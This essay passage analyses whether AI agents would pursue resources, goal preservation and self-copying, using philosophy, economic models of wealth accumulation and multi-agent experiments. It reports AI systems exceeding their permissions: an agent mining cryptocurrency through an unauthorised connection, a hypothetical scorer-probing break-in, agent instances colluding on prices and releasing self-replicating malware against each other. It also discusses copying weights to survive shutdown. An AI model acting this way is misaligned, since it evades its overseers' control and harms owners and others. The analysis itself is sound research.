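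The difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power is attractive for almost any goal, unless the alternative is already very good or pursuing power requires giving up too much. He expects the argument to be much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

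### Having money and trying to get it

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks the usual argument confuses two claims. Having more resources may help an agent, but it doesn't follow that the agent should try to get them. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the milk.

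Suppose that values at the fork again run evenly from 0 to 1, but taking the right path carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent's chance of going right falls from 75% to about 65%. With a penalty of 0.25, the chance is almost exactly 50%, and having three outcomes instead of one no longer gives the right path an advantage.

Gallow tests the argument on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. He finds that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more choices later. The second bias supports Bostrom on goal preservation, though Gallow also gives a counterexample. Suppose Sia wants to press the left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right-hand button instead, and pressing the right-hand button leaves her wanting only to press the left-hand one. Changing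 her goal back and forth can therefore be part of the best way to achieve her original goal.

He does not find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. A bias towards having more choices later may overlap with a bias towards resources in a particular case, but the two differ, because a rich agent with one overriding obligation may have fewer real choices than a poor agent with no obligations.

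One reply is that getting resources would have smaller drawbacks for more capable agents. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right about time and effort, which an agent might dislike spending. It is less persuasive when the agent spends some of a resource to get more of it. If the archive agent can safely turn one pound into two by next year, and it values pounds only for the disks they buy, it doesn't need any unusual desire to find the trade worthwhile.

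Another objection is that most agents with randomly chosen desires would gather power early and use it later. In an online discussion, Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what such agents would do in such a case. He added that the answer depends on whether the agent settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, or chooses afresh at each step.

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, criticises an earlier step, the claim that money "promotes" a goal. On one account, promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it. But an extra million pounds might raise the archive's chance of lasting 200 years from 99% to 99.001%, which is a rather weak basis for predicting what the agent will do. Sharadin argues that existing accounts of promotion do not support the conclusions about danger that people have drawn from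 instrumental convergence.

The strength of the drive matters as much as its existence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which seek power without always trying to destroy every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The archive agent's desire for money could likewise be real but limited. An agent that needs disks still has a reason to get money to buy them, but these criticisms count against predicting that it will keep seeking money long after it has enough.

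### Could only living things have such a drive?

A different group of critics thinks that real goals and drives come from life itself. Heylighen (2026) makes the most detailed case in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. An organism must constantly rebuild its own parts or it dies. Unlike a river that is drying up, a thirsty animal travels to find water, because natural selection removed the animals that didn't. It left the survivors with internal mechanisms that stand in for selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. For Heylighen, values begin with the difference between what helps an organism keep going and what threatens it.

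Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, do not rebuild themselves. Engineers keep the electricity on, and if the power failed, the model would stop. People also select AI systems for usefulness, which Heylighen thinks makes the systems submissive rather than competitive. He concludes that they have acquired preferences but no inherent values, and that their goals come from their users.

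This is a good reason to doubt that a language model wants to survive for its own sake. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a wish, because it begins with a goal from any source. Heylighen accepts that an AI system can form goals that serve the one its user gave it, and the archive agent's search for money is such a goal. The agent might feel no distress at letting the power fail in an empty building, but still pay the electricity bill for the building that holds the disks.

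He therefore needs his second argument, which is about computation. An agent that tried to check every possible way to serve its goal would never finish. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A goal such as removing every possible obstacle is harder still, because the list of obstacles would include termites, rust and sunspots and would never end. Language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible given human writing, which is full of human values. He says that a language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never suggest using people as raw material.

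Heylighen is probably right that common sense learned from text rules out many bizarre plans. But fundraising is an ordinary plan, and anyone who has read about libraries would think of a budget almost at once. So would a model trained on what such people wrote. Humans can't examine 10⁸⁸ possibilities either, and they look for money all the time. The texts also include crime novels, histories of coups and newspaper reports of fraud, which can make some bad plans seem plausible. Heylighen gives the example of an AI system that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss. He thinks training can prevent this, but it is a harmful intermediate step that serves an assigned goal and needs no drive to survive.

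*How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) draws a closer link to reproduction. Van Hateren wants to explain how a word or an internal signal can mean something to the agent that uses it, rather than only to the people who built the agent. He starts with fitness, which he defines as an organism's expected rate of reproduction. An organism can't measure its fitness directly, but he proposes that it carries a rough internal estimate, built from signals such as hunger and danger. The organism makes larger random changes to its behaviour or structure when the estimate is low, because staying as it is will probably end badly, and changes little when the estimate is high. Most random changes fail, but the few that succeed can spread quickly because the organisms that have them multiply.

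According to van Hateren, raising this estimate is the organism's ultimate goal, and finding food is a subgoal that serves it. He contrasts this with robots bred for speed, where speed is the experimenter's goal because the experimenter chooses to let fast robots reproduce. A living thing can give up speed if something else helps it reproduce more.

On this view, the archive agent doesn't have a goal of its own. That may matter a good deal to whether the word "disk" means anything to the agent, but it would still order and pay for the same disks. Whose goal it is therefore doesn't settle whether an agent will seek resources.

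Van Hateren also considers agents that reproduce and change by themselves, but in which designers have replaced the estimate of fitness with an assigned goal. He predicts that if the designers can't protect that goal from change, it will gradually turn into a goal of reproducing. He expects this to happen faster in more intelligent agents, because they revise their subgoals more often. The prediction is a reason to worry about populations of self-copying agents, but it doesn't apply to a single agent that never copies itself. He notes that people could control which agents reproduce, as livestock breeders do, though he thinks intelligent agents might resist.

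In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the simpler argument that humans want to dominate one another because evolution gave them a survival instinct, and that machines, which never evolved, have no such urge unless somebody builds it in. This seems right about dominance for its own sake. The archive agent has no reason to mind being the second-richest archive in the country, though a person might. But it is not a good argument against a purely practical motive. Tarsney quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which applies to a robot whether or not it has a survival instinct.

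### Rewards and imitation

Training could also lead a machine to seek resources, even if no one assigned it a goal. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a model's weights so that actions which earned a reward become more likely. Suppose the archive agent's model had practised on thousands of simulated businesses, and those with more cash nearly always scored higher. It might keep gathering cash even where cash was useless. This resembles Kaplan's suggestion about people who strive for wealth although it no longer brings them more children. Heylighen too compares reinforcement learning to natural selection. This selection doesn't require the agent to reproduce, because training can keep changing a single set of weights, much as the car manufacturer keeps revising a design.

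An agent may also seek resources because it imitates people, who did evolve. A model that learns to continue human writing learns how people talk about money, promotion and power. It may then act like an ambitious person in situations like those where ambitious people usually appear.

These explanations predict different behaviour when someone offers the archive agent money that expires before the agent can spend any. An agent that seeks money only for disks should ignore the offer. One with a habit left over from training might take it anyway, and one that imitates people might do whatever seems natural for the character it is playing. Ordinary money would be a poor test, because a little more of it nearly always adds a little safety.

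Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent for software tasks. They reported that it had made an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the company's computing power to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to do either. ROME was acquiring resources in a fairly literal sense, even though it didn't evolve by natural selection.

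The reason for the mining is much less clear. The researchers treated it as a side effect of training the agent to use tools, and it would not obviously have helped with the agent's software tasks. It might have been a step in a plan, a habit that training happened to reward, or an imitation of the many online guides to mining. If ROME had no use for the money, the case supports the idea that training can produce resource-seeking behaviour, but it is weak evidence for instrumental convergence.

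The motive would be clearer if an agent taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers and its working notes showed that it wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked.

The break-in would fit Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument better than the mining does. The agent has a scored task, and access to someone else's computers looks useful for it. That would be enough to explain the break-in, without supposing that the agent wants to dominate the company or leave descendants.

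Even then, researchers wouldn't know how the agent came to care so much about the score. The agent might be trying to do the task its testers gave it, or earlier training might have taught it to care about scorers in general. Researchers could narrow this down by giving the same agent a full description of the scorer before the test. If it wanted access only to understand the scorer, it should then leave the other company's computers alone.

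## How wealth accumulates without reproduction

A wolf can't go on growing by a tenth every year, but a fund may be able to. Suppose an agent holds 1% of the wealth in an economy, earns 5% a year and reinvests all of it, while everyone else's wealth grows by 2% a year. After one year its share has risen only to about 1.03%. But its wealth keeps growing about 2.9% a year relative to theirs, because 1.05/1.02 is about 1.029. The others start with 99 times as much, so the agent catches up when

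(1.05/1.02)^years = 99

This takes about 159 years, and after 234 years the agent holds 90%. There is still only one agent.

The agent doesn't have to invest better than anyone else. If everyone earns 5% but other people spend three of those percentage points, their wealth grows by 2% and the agent overtakes them on the same date.

### Spending, taxes and losses

The agent's own spending matters just as much. If it spends one percentage point of its return each year, its wealth grows by 4% a year and its share of total wealth takes about 237 years to reach half. If it spends three points, its share stays at 1%.

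A tax that takes a fifth of the agent's return has the same effect as spending one point. A yearly tax of 1% on everyone's wealth doesn't change the agent's share if the government spends the proceeds, because the agent's wealth and everyone else's shrink by the same factor. Taxes hold the agent back only if they fall more heavily on it than on others, as a tax on very large fortunes would.

Losing everything is a bigger danger. If there is a 1% chance each year that a government seizes the whole fund, or that a fraud or a war destroys it, the agent has only about a 20% chance of keeping it for 159 years. The agent could reduce this risk by dividing the fund between ten places and evening out what is left every year. If the risks in the ten places are independent, the agent is almost certain to keep something, and it typically reaches half of all wealth after about 250 years. One agent can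 manage all ten accounts, but the plan fails if one government can seize them all.

Returns also tend to fall as a fund grows. A small fund can put all its money into a few excellent opportunities, while a fund that owns half the economy has to accept ordinary ones. Suppose the agent's three-point advantage shrinks as its share rises, falling to 1.5 points when it holds half. Reaching half then takes about 190 years, not much longer than before, but reaching 90% takes about 540. If the good opportunities run out when the agent holds a tenth of the economy, its share stays at a tenth.

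An agent's wealth also depends on how much it stakes on each opportunity. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet doubles the stake on heads and loses it on tails. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth in every round, but a gambler who does this has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten rounds. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) discusses a better rule for getting rich, the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth. With this coin, a gambler who follows it stakes a fifth of their money each time and typically has about seven and a half times as much after 100 rounds. An agent that cares only about its expected wealth would stake everything, so having that goal does not reliably make an agent rich.

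### The most patient household

The philosopher and mathematician Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that if some people were more patient than others, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in Mitra and Sorger, 2013, *On Ramsey's conjecture*).

The economist Robert Becker made this precise in 1980. His model has a fixed number of households that live forever. They earn wages and can own capital, such as machines, which they rent to firms. Nobody can borrow, so a household's capital can't fall below zero. Each household has a time-preference rate, which measures how much less it values future enjoyment than present enjoyment. A household with a rate of 4% treats enjoyment a year from now as worth about 4% less than the same enjoyment today.

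Suppose one household has a rate of 2% and all the others have a rate of 4%. While capital yields 5% after wear and tear, they all have a reason to save. But each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so the yield falls as machines accumulate. Once the yield is below 4%, the less patient households prefer to spend some of their savings, while the patient one is still willing to hold more. Becker proved that such an economy can stay unchanged only when the yield has fallen to 2%, the patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

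In Becker's model everyone's return falls together, until only the most patient household thinks saving is worthwhile. Falling returns therefore don't protect the other households, unlike in the example with the fund. The most patient household's wealth stops growing when the yield reaches 2%, because it is then content to spend all its income.

The ban on borrowing partly protects the less patient households. Mitra and Sorger report that in 1982 Bewley studied a similar economy without the ban and found that these households consume nothing after a finite time, because they have in effect promised all their future wages to pay for earlier spending. In Becker's version, they are poor in capital but can still buy things.

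Whether the economy reaches Becker's final state depends on how the model treats time. Economists who divided time into separate periods, as Becker did, found cases in which less patient households repeatedly regain capital, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of it. Mitra and Sorger treated time as continuous, as Ramsey had, and proved that the most patient household eventually owns everything and keeps it. Because the outcome depends on such a technical choice, these models are better evidence that wealth moves toward more patient households than that the most patient one will end up with all of it.

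The patient household wins because it accepts a return that the others think too low. None of these households has children, so it can't win by leaving more descendants.

An artificial agent might not be that patient. Money is useless to the archive agent once its 200 years are over, so by year 190 it should be drawing down its savings to buy better disks. An agent whose goal has no end date would be much closer to Ramsey's thrifty class, provided it cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present.

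### Patience and accurate beliefs

Becker's households know all future prices, but real investors disagree about what will happen. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, Blume and Easley (2006) asked which investors keep their wealth when beliefs differ. Their main result concerns complete markets, where for every possible future event people can buy a contract that pays out only if that event happens. In such a market, the archive agent could insure itself today against a flood in year 40 or a shortage of disks in year 90.

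In such markets, an investor's long-run fate depends on a survival index. When the same kind of event repeats with fixed probabilities, the index is

survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error

The discount factor is the weight an investor gives to next year relative to this year, so a more patient investor has a factor closer to 1. The belief error is the average of log(true probability / believed probability), weighted by how often each event occurs. It is zero for someone whose beliefs are exactly right.

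For example, suppose half of all years are wet, and three investors trade contracts on the weather:

| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance of a wet year | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.96 | 50% | −0.041 |
| Ben | 0.97 | 60% | −0.051 |
| Cara | 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |

If only Anna and Ben trade, Anna ends up with nearly everything. Ben is slightly more patient, but he keeps paying too much for contracts on wet years, which costs him more than his patience gains. If Cara joins them, she outlasts both, because her patience more than makes up for being just as wrong as Ben.

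Surprisingly, their attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives. In complete markets, each investor buys consumption in each possible future until another pound spent there would be worth no more to them than a pound spent elsewhere. Anna and Ben face the same prices, so the prices cancel when we compare them:

Anna's marginal utility / Ben's marginal utility = constant × (Ben's discount factor / Anna's)^years × (Ben's probability for what happened / Anna's)

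Marginal utility is the value to someone of a little more consumption. With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side shrinks by about 1% a year on average. If the economy has a limited amount of goods, Anna's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because she can't consume more than the economy has. Ben's must therefore rise without limit, so he is left with almost nothing. His attitude to risk may affect how fast he becomes poor, but not whether he does, because the right-hand side contains only patience and beliefs.

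The proof assumes that investors would give up almost anything to avoid ending up with nothing, so the gambler who stakes everything on one coin is not a counterexample. This assumption is reasonable for people, who need to eat, but it could easily be false of an artificial agent, in which case attitudes to risk would matter again. The proof also assumes an economy of limited size, so it doesn't directly cover one that grows by 2% or more every year.

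Investors can also improve their beliefs by learning. Blume and Easley explain that, other things equal, the market favours those who learn the true probabilities over those who never do. Among good learners, it favours those who had less to learn at the start. But Blume and Easley show in a later paper that an investor can meet the earlier conditions for survival and still not survive.

Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody sells a contract that pays out if a court changes the law on trusts in 2150. Blume and Easley's result can fail when such contracts are missing, because accurate investors may save too little. Suppose the only investment for sale is a share in a gold mine, and some investors are far too optimistic about it. They push up the price until the accurate investors expect a poor return and sensibly spend more of their money now, which can leave the optimists with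 all the wealth. An artificial agent with excellent forecasts might therefore lose out to a less accurate one that saves more.

### Firms that grow and firms that others copy

Firms seem closer to living things than savers do, since they start up, compete and close down. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argued that markets select firms by a process like natural selection. A firm that makes a profit survives and one that makes losses disappears, whatever its managers were trying to do. To survive, a firm doesn't have to make the largest possible profit, only do better than its actual competitors.

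To show that this needs no foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while everyone still driving is on that road. An observer might think they had planned well. If the stations moved to another road, different travellers would seem to have planned well, though none had changed course.

Neither the travellers nor the firms in this part of Alchian's argument reproduce. Some last longer than others, as in Godfrey-Smith's Culling. In Alchian's business example, wages rise and every employer denies having changed the number of workers. The average firm can still end up using less labour, because firms that already used less have lower costs and are more likely to survive.

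Luck can also make a firm last. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer has a lead. According to Alchian, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if they passed the game on to their heirs. Luck can also keep agents rich. If 1,000 identical agents each face a 1% yearly risk of losing everything, about 200 will still have their wealth after 159 years, even though their strategy was no better than the others'.

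When Alchian introduces firms that try to learn, imitation serves as a substitute for heredity. Managers can't tell exactly why a rival succeeds, so they copy its prices, advertising or accounting rules. Some copy badly and happen to make an improvement, which others then copy. Ways of doing business can therefore spread without any firm having offspring.

The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 to comparing firms with organisms. *Economics and Biology* (2020) quotes her main argument, which starts from Darwin's reasoning that organisms must struggle for existence because they tend to multiply, yet their numbers stay roughly constant. Firms have no comparable process that keeps creating more of them than can survive. To explain why firms compete, economists therefore have to refer to motives, and they usually assume that people in business like making money.

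Penrose also thought that biological language made the growth of large firms look natural or even inevitable. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* traces this worry partly to her political experience, and notes that she cited a Rockefeller who had compared big business to a fine rose that a gardener grows by sacrificing the other buds. Alchian replied that he used biology only to make the theory clearer. Penrose answered by quoting his own statement that his approach embodied the principles of natural selection.

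Penrose was right that firms don't reproduce, and that something else has to explain where new competitors come from. Her point doesn't refute the example of the travellers, which explains only who is left, but it is more of a problem for anyone predicting that rivals will keep appearing until profits vanish. If nobody sets up a competitor, a rich firm can stay rich for a century without doing anything remarkable. Levallois reports that Penrose became friendlier to evolutionary thinking in economics later in life.

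In *Edith Penrose*, Langlois (2024) explains Penrose's view that firms grow because they usually have to buy resources in large lumps, so they have some left over and look for profitable ways to use them. During the Second World War, the Hercules Powder Company developed a cellulose gum to replace a lubricant it could no longer get. The company was sure that the gum had other uses but didn't know what they were, so it advertised for suggestions. It soon had a wide variety of customers and had grown without copying itself.

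On this account, management limits how fast a firm can grow, because a firm can't acquire all the resources it needs at once and new managers take time to learn how it works. An artificial agent might avoid this limit by starting more instances of itself that already have its knowledge. Copying could then speed up accumulation, though accumulation doesn't require it.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter argue that a firm that did well this year does the same things next year because it has routines, which are regular ways of setting prices, hiring people or deciding what to research. Profit and luck don't explain this continuity. Nelson and Winter compare the role of routines to that of genes. A bakery keeps its recipe and its way of ordering flour after all its original bakers have left.

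In their model, as Blume and Easley describe it, firms expand using the profits they keep, so the firms with the most profitable routines expand fastest and come to dominate the market. A profitable routine becomes more common because it governs more of the industry's machines and workers, although the number of firms that use it may not change.

A good routine can also spread in other ways. If the bakery opens a second branch with the same recipe, that looks a little like reproduction, though one owner still collects the profits. If a rival copies the recipe, the routine spreads but the first bakery may get poorer. The number of bakeries using the recipe is therefore a poor guide to who is rich.

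Nelson and Winter's model also keeps prices fixed, so its outcome is simpler than a real market's would be. When Blume and Easley let prices respond, a firm's advantage could change as its rivals grew or shrank, and inefficient firms sometimes drove out efficient ones.

Being good at making money for one's owners doesn't ensure survival. Dutta and Radner showed this in 1999 for firms that try to pay their owners the largest expected dividends, counting later payments for less. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve. Suppose its reserve covers four bad years in a row and each year has a one-in-four chance of being bad. The chance that any given five years will all be bad is only about one in 1,000, but such a run will almost certainly come eventually. A firm that let its reserve keep growing would have a better chance of surviving, though its owners would have to wait longer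 for their money.

### Trade, long life and secure property

An artificial agent can gain wealth in the way these models describe only if it can trade. If it is allowed to hold only cash, it can't reinvest at 5%, and if nobody will sign a contract with it, even perfect forecasts of disk prices won't make it richer. It would face a less complete market than its competitors, so Blume and Easley's reasons for expecting accurate investors to win would apply to it less well.

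To accumulate wealth without copying itself, an agent would also have to stay patient. Becker's households live forever and their preferences never change, whereas a rich family's heirs may prefer to spend. Software could come closer to Becker's households, as long as someone keeps it running. But whoever controls the agent could retrain it, and one change to its goal could make even the most patient saver in the economy spend heavily. Patience would therefore help the agent very little unless it could also preserve its goal.

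The models become less realistic as one holder gets very rich. Becker's patient household treats the yield on capital as something it can't influence, even after it owns every machine. A real owner in that position could build fewer machines to charge more for each. This might let an agent get more from its wealth than the model predicts, but it would also give others a stronger reason to take that wealth away.

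Becker's model assumes that property is perfectly secure, which may be the hardest assumption to apply to AI systems. The law determines whether an AI system can own anything, and the archive agent's savings probably belong to the library. If the library's director withdrew the surplus every year, the fund would stop growing, however well the agent invested. An agent with a 0.1% yearly risk of losing everything has about an 85% chance of keeping its fund for 159 years, but at a 5% risk the chance falls to about one in 3,500. The risk probably rises with the agent's share of wealth. A government that ignores an agent with 1% of the wealth might well act once the agent holds 40%, which happens after about 145 years in the original example.

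## When copying itself would serve an agent's goal

Even a well-invested fund won't help the archive agent if the only machine it runs on burns down. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that a drive for self-preservation promotes replication. He lists resource acquisition as a separate drive and links it to physical expansion. On this view, a copy mainly protects the agent against being destroyed. The archive agent can compare the price of a copy with that of other protection, such as a fireproof room.

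### How much safety another copy buys

Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of failing over some period, and one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. In general, if each of n copies fails with probability p,

chance that at least one survives = 1 − pⁿ

One copy gives 80%, and three give 99.2%. A fourth adds only about 0.6 of a percentage point.

Real copies usually have something in common, such as faulty software, an electricity supplier or a government that could ban them. A common-cause loss is a single event that destroys or disables all copies at once. If its probability is c,

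chance that at least one survives = (1 − c) × (1 − pⁿ)

| Copies | Independent 20% risks only | With a 5% common-cause risk as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 96% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 94.97% |
| A million | Almost 100% | Just under 95% |

Suppose the agent values the archive's survival at £1 million, and each extra copy costs £10,000. Allowing for the common-cause risk, the third copy is worth about £30,000 and the fourth about £6,000, so the agent should stop at three. Halving the common-cause risk would then be worth about £25,000, so moving one copy to another country, or having a different kind of program do some of the work, could be a better use of money than a fourth copy.

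The archive has to last 200 years, so it also matters whether lost copies are replaced. If the 20% risk applies to each decade and nobody replaces lost copies, three copies have only about a 3% chance that any will still be running at the end. If the survivors restore the number to three after every decade, the chance is about 85%. Starting with five and restoring the number to five raises it to over 99%. This takes a lot of copying over the 200 years, although there are never more than five agents. A 5% common-cause risk in each decade would limit the chance to about 36%, however many copies there were.

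The agent could get much of this protection without a second running copy. The library could keep a file containing its weights, instruction and notes, and start a replacement whenever the current agent failed. That would be cheaper, but it would work only if the librarians still wanted the agent back.

Copies of one model may also fail together because they make similar decisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a programming project in which 30 agents running the same model started work at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the program. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity, and each kept submitting its own jobs. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

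Storing copies in different countries does not protect against a mistake they would all make. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and probably won't all run the same model.

### Extra workers and extra machines

Copies can also work at the same time. If the archive agent has a million files to convert to a new format, ten copies could each convert 100,000. But some work has to happen in sequence, such as choosing the format before converting anything. If this makes up a tenth of the job, n copies work

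1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

times as fast as one. Ten copies are about 5.3 times as fast and a hundred are about 9.2 times as fast, but no number of copies can be ten times as fast.

When Anthropic had agents look for security flaws in software, a group of 45 with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and about half of its discoveries were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Where both searched, the two methods seemed to need similar amounts of text per flaw. Anthropic still expects groups that specialise and coordinate to do better in future.

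Coordination was harder when the agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic also had groups of agents build an online fantasy game, and all the resulting games were bad. As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller fraction of their contributions made it into the shared program, and the drop was steep for two of the older models.

Each copy needs computing power, so an agent with one busy chip gains little by running ten copies on it. To benefit, it has to get more hardware first, or start copies that can earn enough to pay for their own. It doesn't have to keep the copies permanently. The archive agent could start ten copies on Monday, convert the files and stop nine of them on Friday.

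An agent that runs on a company's servers may be able to start more instances just by paying for them. This lets it do more work but gives it little protection, because the company can switch off every instance. Copying the weights to machines with different owners would protect it better, but the agent may have no access to its weights.

### Copies with different interests

A copy is useful insurance only if it will pursue what the original wants. Even a perfect copy may not do so if the goal contains the word "I", because the copy may take "I" to mean itself.

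If an agent's goal is "the records stay readable", a copy with the same goal will work toward the same outcome. If the goal is "I run the archive", the copy will compete with the original, because "I" in the copy's goal refers to the copy, and only one of them can run the archive. Likewise, an agent that wants as much money as possible in its own account has no reason to pay for a copy with a separate account, unless it can make the copy share its money.

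Self-preservation has the same ambiguity. An agent that wants some agent like itself to exist can serve that goal well by starting copies elsewhere. If an agent wants its current running instance to continue, a copy in another country doesn't directly serve that goal, although the copy might help defend the instance. Omohundro's link between self-preservation and replication is much stronger for the first kind of agent.

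Copies that begin with the same goal may also come to pursue different ones as they meet different people, collect different notes or miss an update. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of turning against the archive, perhaps by selling the disks, and one such copy is enough to ruin it. With 100 copies, the risk of ruin is about 63%. If each copy also has the original 20% chance of failing, and all these risks are independent, the archive has a 96.3% chance of surviving with three copies, 95.9% with four and 90.4% with ten.

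In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) considers a more extreme conflict between an AI system and its creations. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It operates in what he calls a jungle economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. The paperclip AI starts with no power, and Gans assumes it can gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in accumulating it.

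In Gans's definition, the creator has a control problem if three conditions hold:

1. The new AI has different interests from its creator.
2. It wants more resources than the creator and all weaker agents hold between them.
3. It is stronger than its creator.

The power specialist meets all three conditions and would take the paperclip AI's resources. A paperclip AI prefers some paperclips to none, so if it foresees this, it will leave the specialist switched off. It can still switch on a research AI that has no power to take anything.

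Gans argues that giving the specialist the goal of handing over what it gains might not prevent this, because the specialist could never be quite sure its job was finished and might keep accumulating power in case its creator needed more. He concedes that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent and can make its improved self keep the original goal. He says he can't settle in the paper whether this is possible.

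Gans describes agents whose goals differ from their creator's. An exact copy that also wants the records to stay readable doesn't meet his first condition, so the archive agent would have no control problem with it. His argument applies to copying if the goal refers to "me" or the copies' goals may drift. He also treats the conflict as certain. If the specialist had a 99% chance of doubling the number of paperclips and a 1% chance of taking everything, an AI that cared only about the expected number would switch it on.

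### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman's account gives more reason to expect cooperation. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) discusses programs that imitate human brains closely enough to do people's work. Such programs would be cheap to copy, and the copies would gradually come to differ from one another. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extends the argument to intelligent software in general and compares such groups to social insects.

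If we treat identical copies as having a relatedness of 1, Hamilton's rule, rb > c, becomes b > c. Sacrifice is then worthwhile whenever the other copies gain more than the one making the sacrifice loses. Full siblings in most animals have a relatedness of one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss.

The archive agent wouldn't need evolution to behave this way. If it cares only about the records, a copy that shuts down so the others can afford electricity gives up nothing it wanted. Shulman thinks that groups that coordinate this well could pose a greater risk of overriding human values, though they might also help solve global coordination problems.

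Cooperation could also change how much copies earn. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that if people can cheaply copy a brain emulation with useful skills, competition will push its wages down to roughly the cost of running it. Each new copy adds to the supply of workers but adds little that is scarce.

Suppose running a copy costs $1 an hour. The first copies earn $20 an hour, and each further copy lowers everyone's pay by one cent. If every copy considers only its own earnings, starting another seems worthwhile as long as pay is above $1. The number of copies therefore grows to 1,900, at which point each earns just enough to cover its running cost and can save nothing. A group that follows one plan would stop at 950 copies, each earning $10.50 an hour, and could save $9,025 an hour in total.

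The coordinated group is much richer with half as many members. But it can keep pay high only if no outsider can offer the same skill. Otherwise, outsiders run their own copies, pay falls towards $1, and whoever owns scarce hardware may collect most of the gains.

If copies followed one plan, rivals would face them as a single competitor. That may be why Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats Shulman's argument as part of a debate about whether one powerful mind will soon rule the world.

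Anthropic's experiments offer mixed evidence about cooperation. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same amount, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. The agents did badly, however, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal benefits the player who chooses it but everyone does worse if they all do it. They all betrayed one another at the same moment. Similar agents may therefore make the same choice even when another would be better for the group.

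### A fight between three instances

Anthropic also tested how instances of the same model behave when their tasks conflict. In each run, three instances had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, disguised their own code and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work. Anthropic describes some of what they released as self-replicating malware, meaning harmful software that copies itself.

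Nobody had asked the agents to copy anything of this kind. But the examples Anthropic describes are scripts, short programs that carry out fixed instructions, rather than copies of the model itself. Even if a script ran in a thousand places, there would still be three agents fighting over the program.

A tool can still prolong an agent's influence. A script that deletes the rival version may keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped. The archive agent could write a harmless tool of this kind, such as a small program that checks the disks every night and copies itself to each new disk. This would spread a useful tool without copying the agent.

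Outcomes varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model reached a truce in 98% of runs, though sometimes one agent forced the others out before letting them back in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended by force or never settled. Some agents apologised, cleaned up their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had assigned. The contest settled the conflict peacefully, but it wouldn't suit an agent that was supposed to protect its goal. The experiment also counts against any simple version of Shulman's idea, because the agents had the same weights and still fought. The incentive to cooperate comes largely from shared goals, which a shared design doesn't guarantee.

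### When people tell models to copy themselves

An agent may have good reasons to copy itself but be unable to. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI systems can carry out the steps. Most of these tests provide little evidence about whether a system would choose to copy itself, because someone gave it the task.

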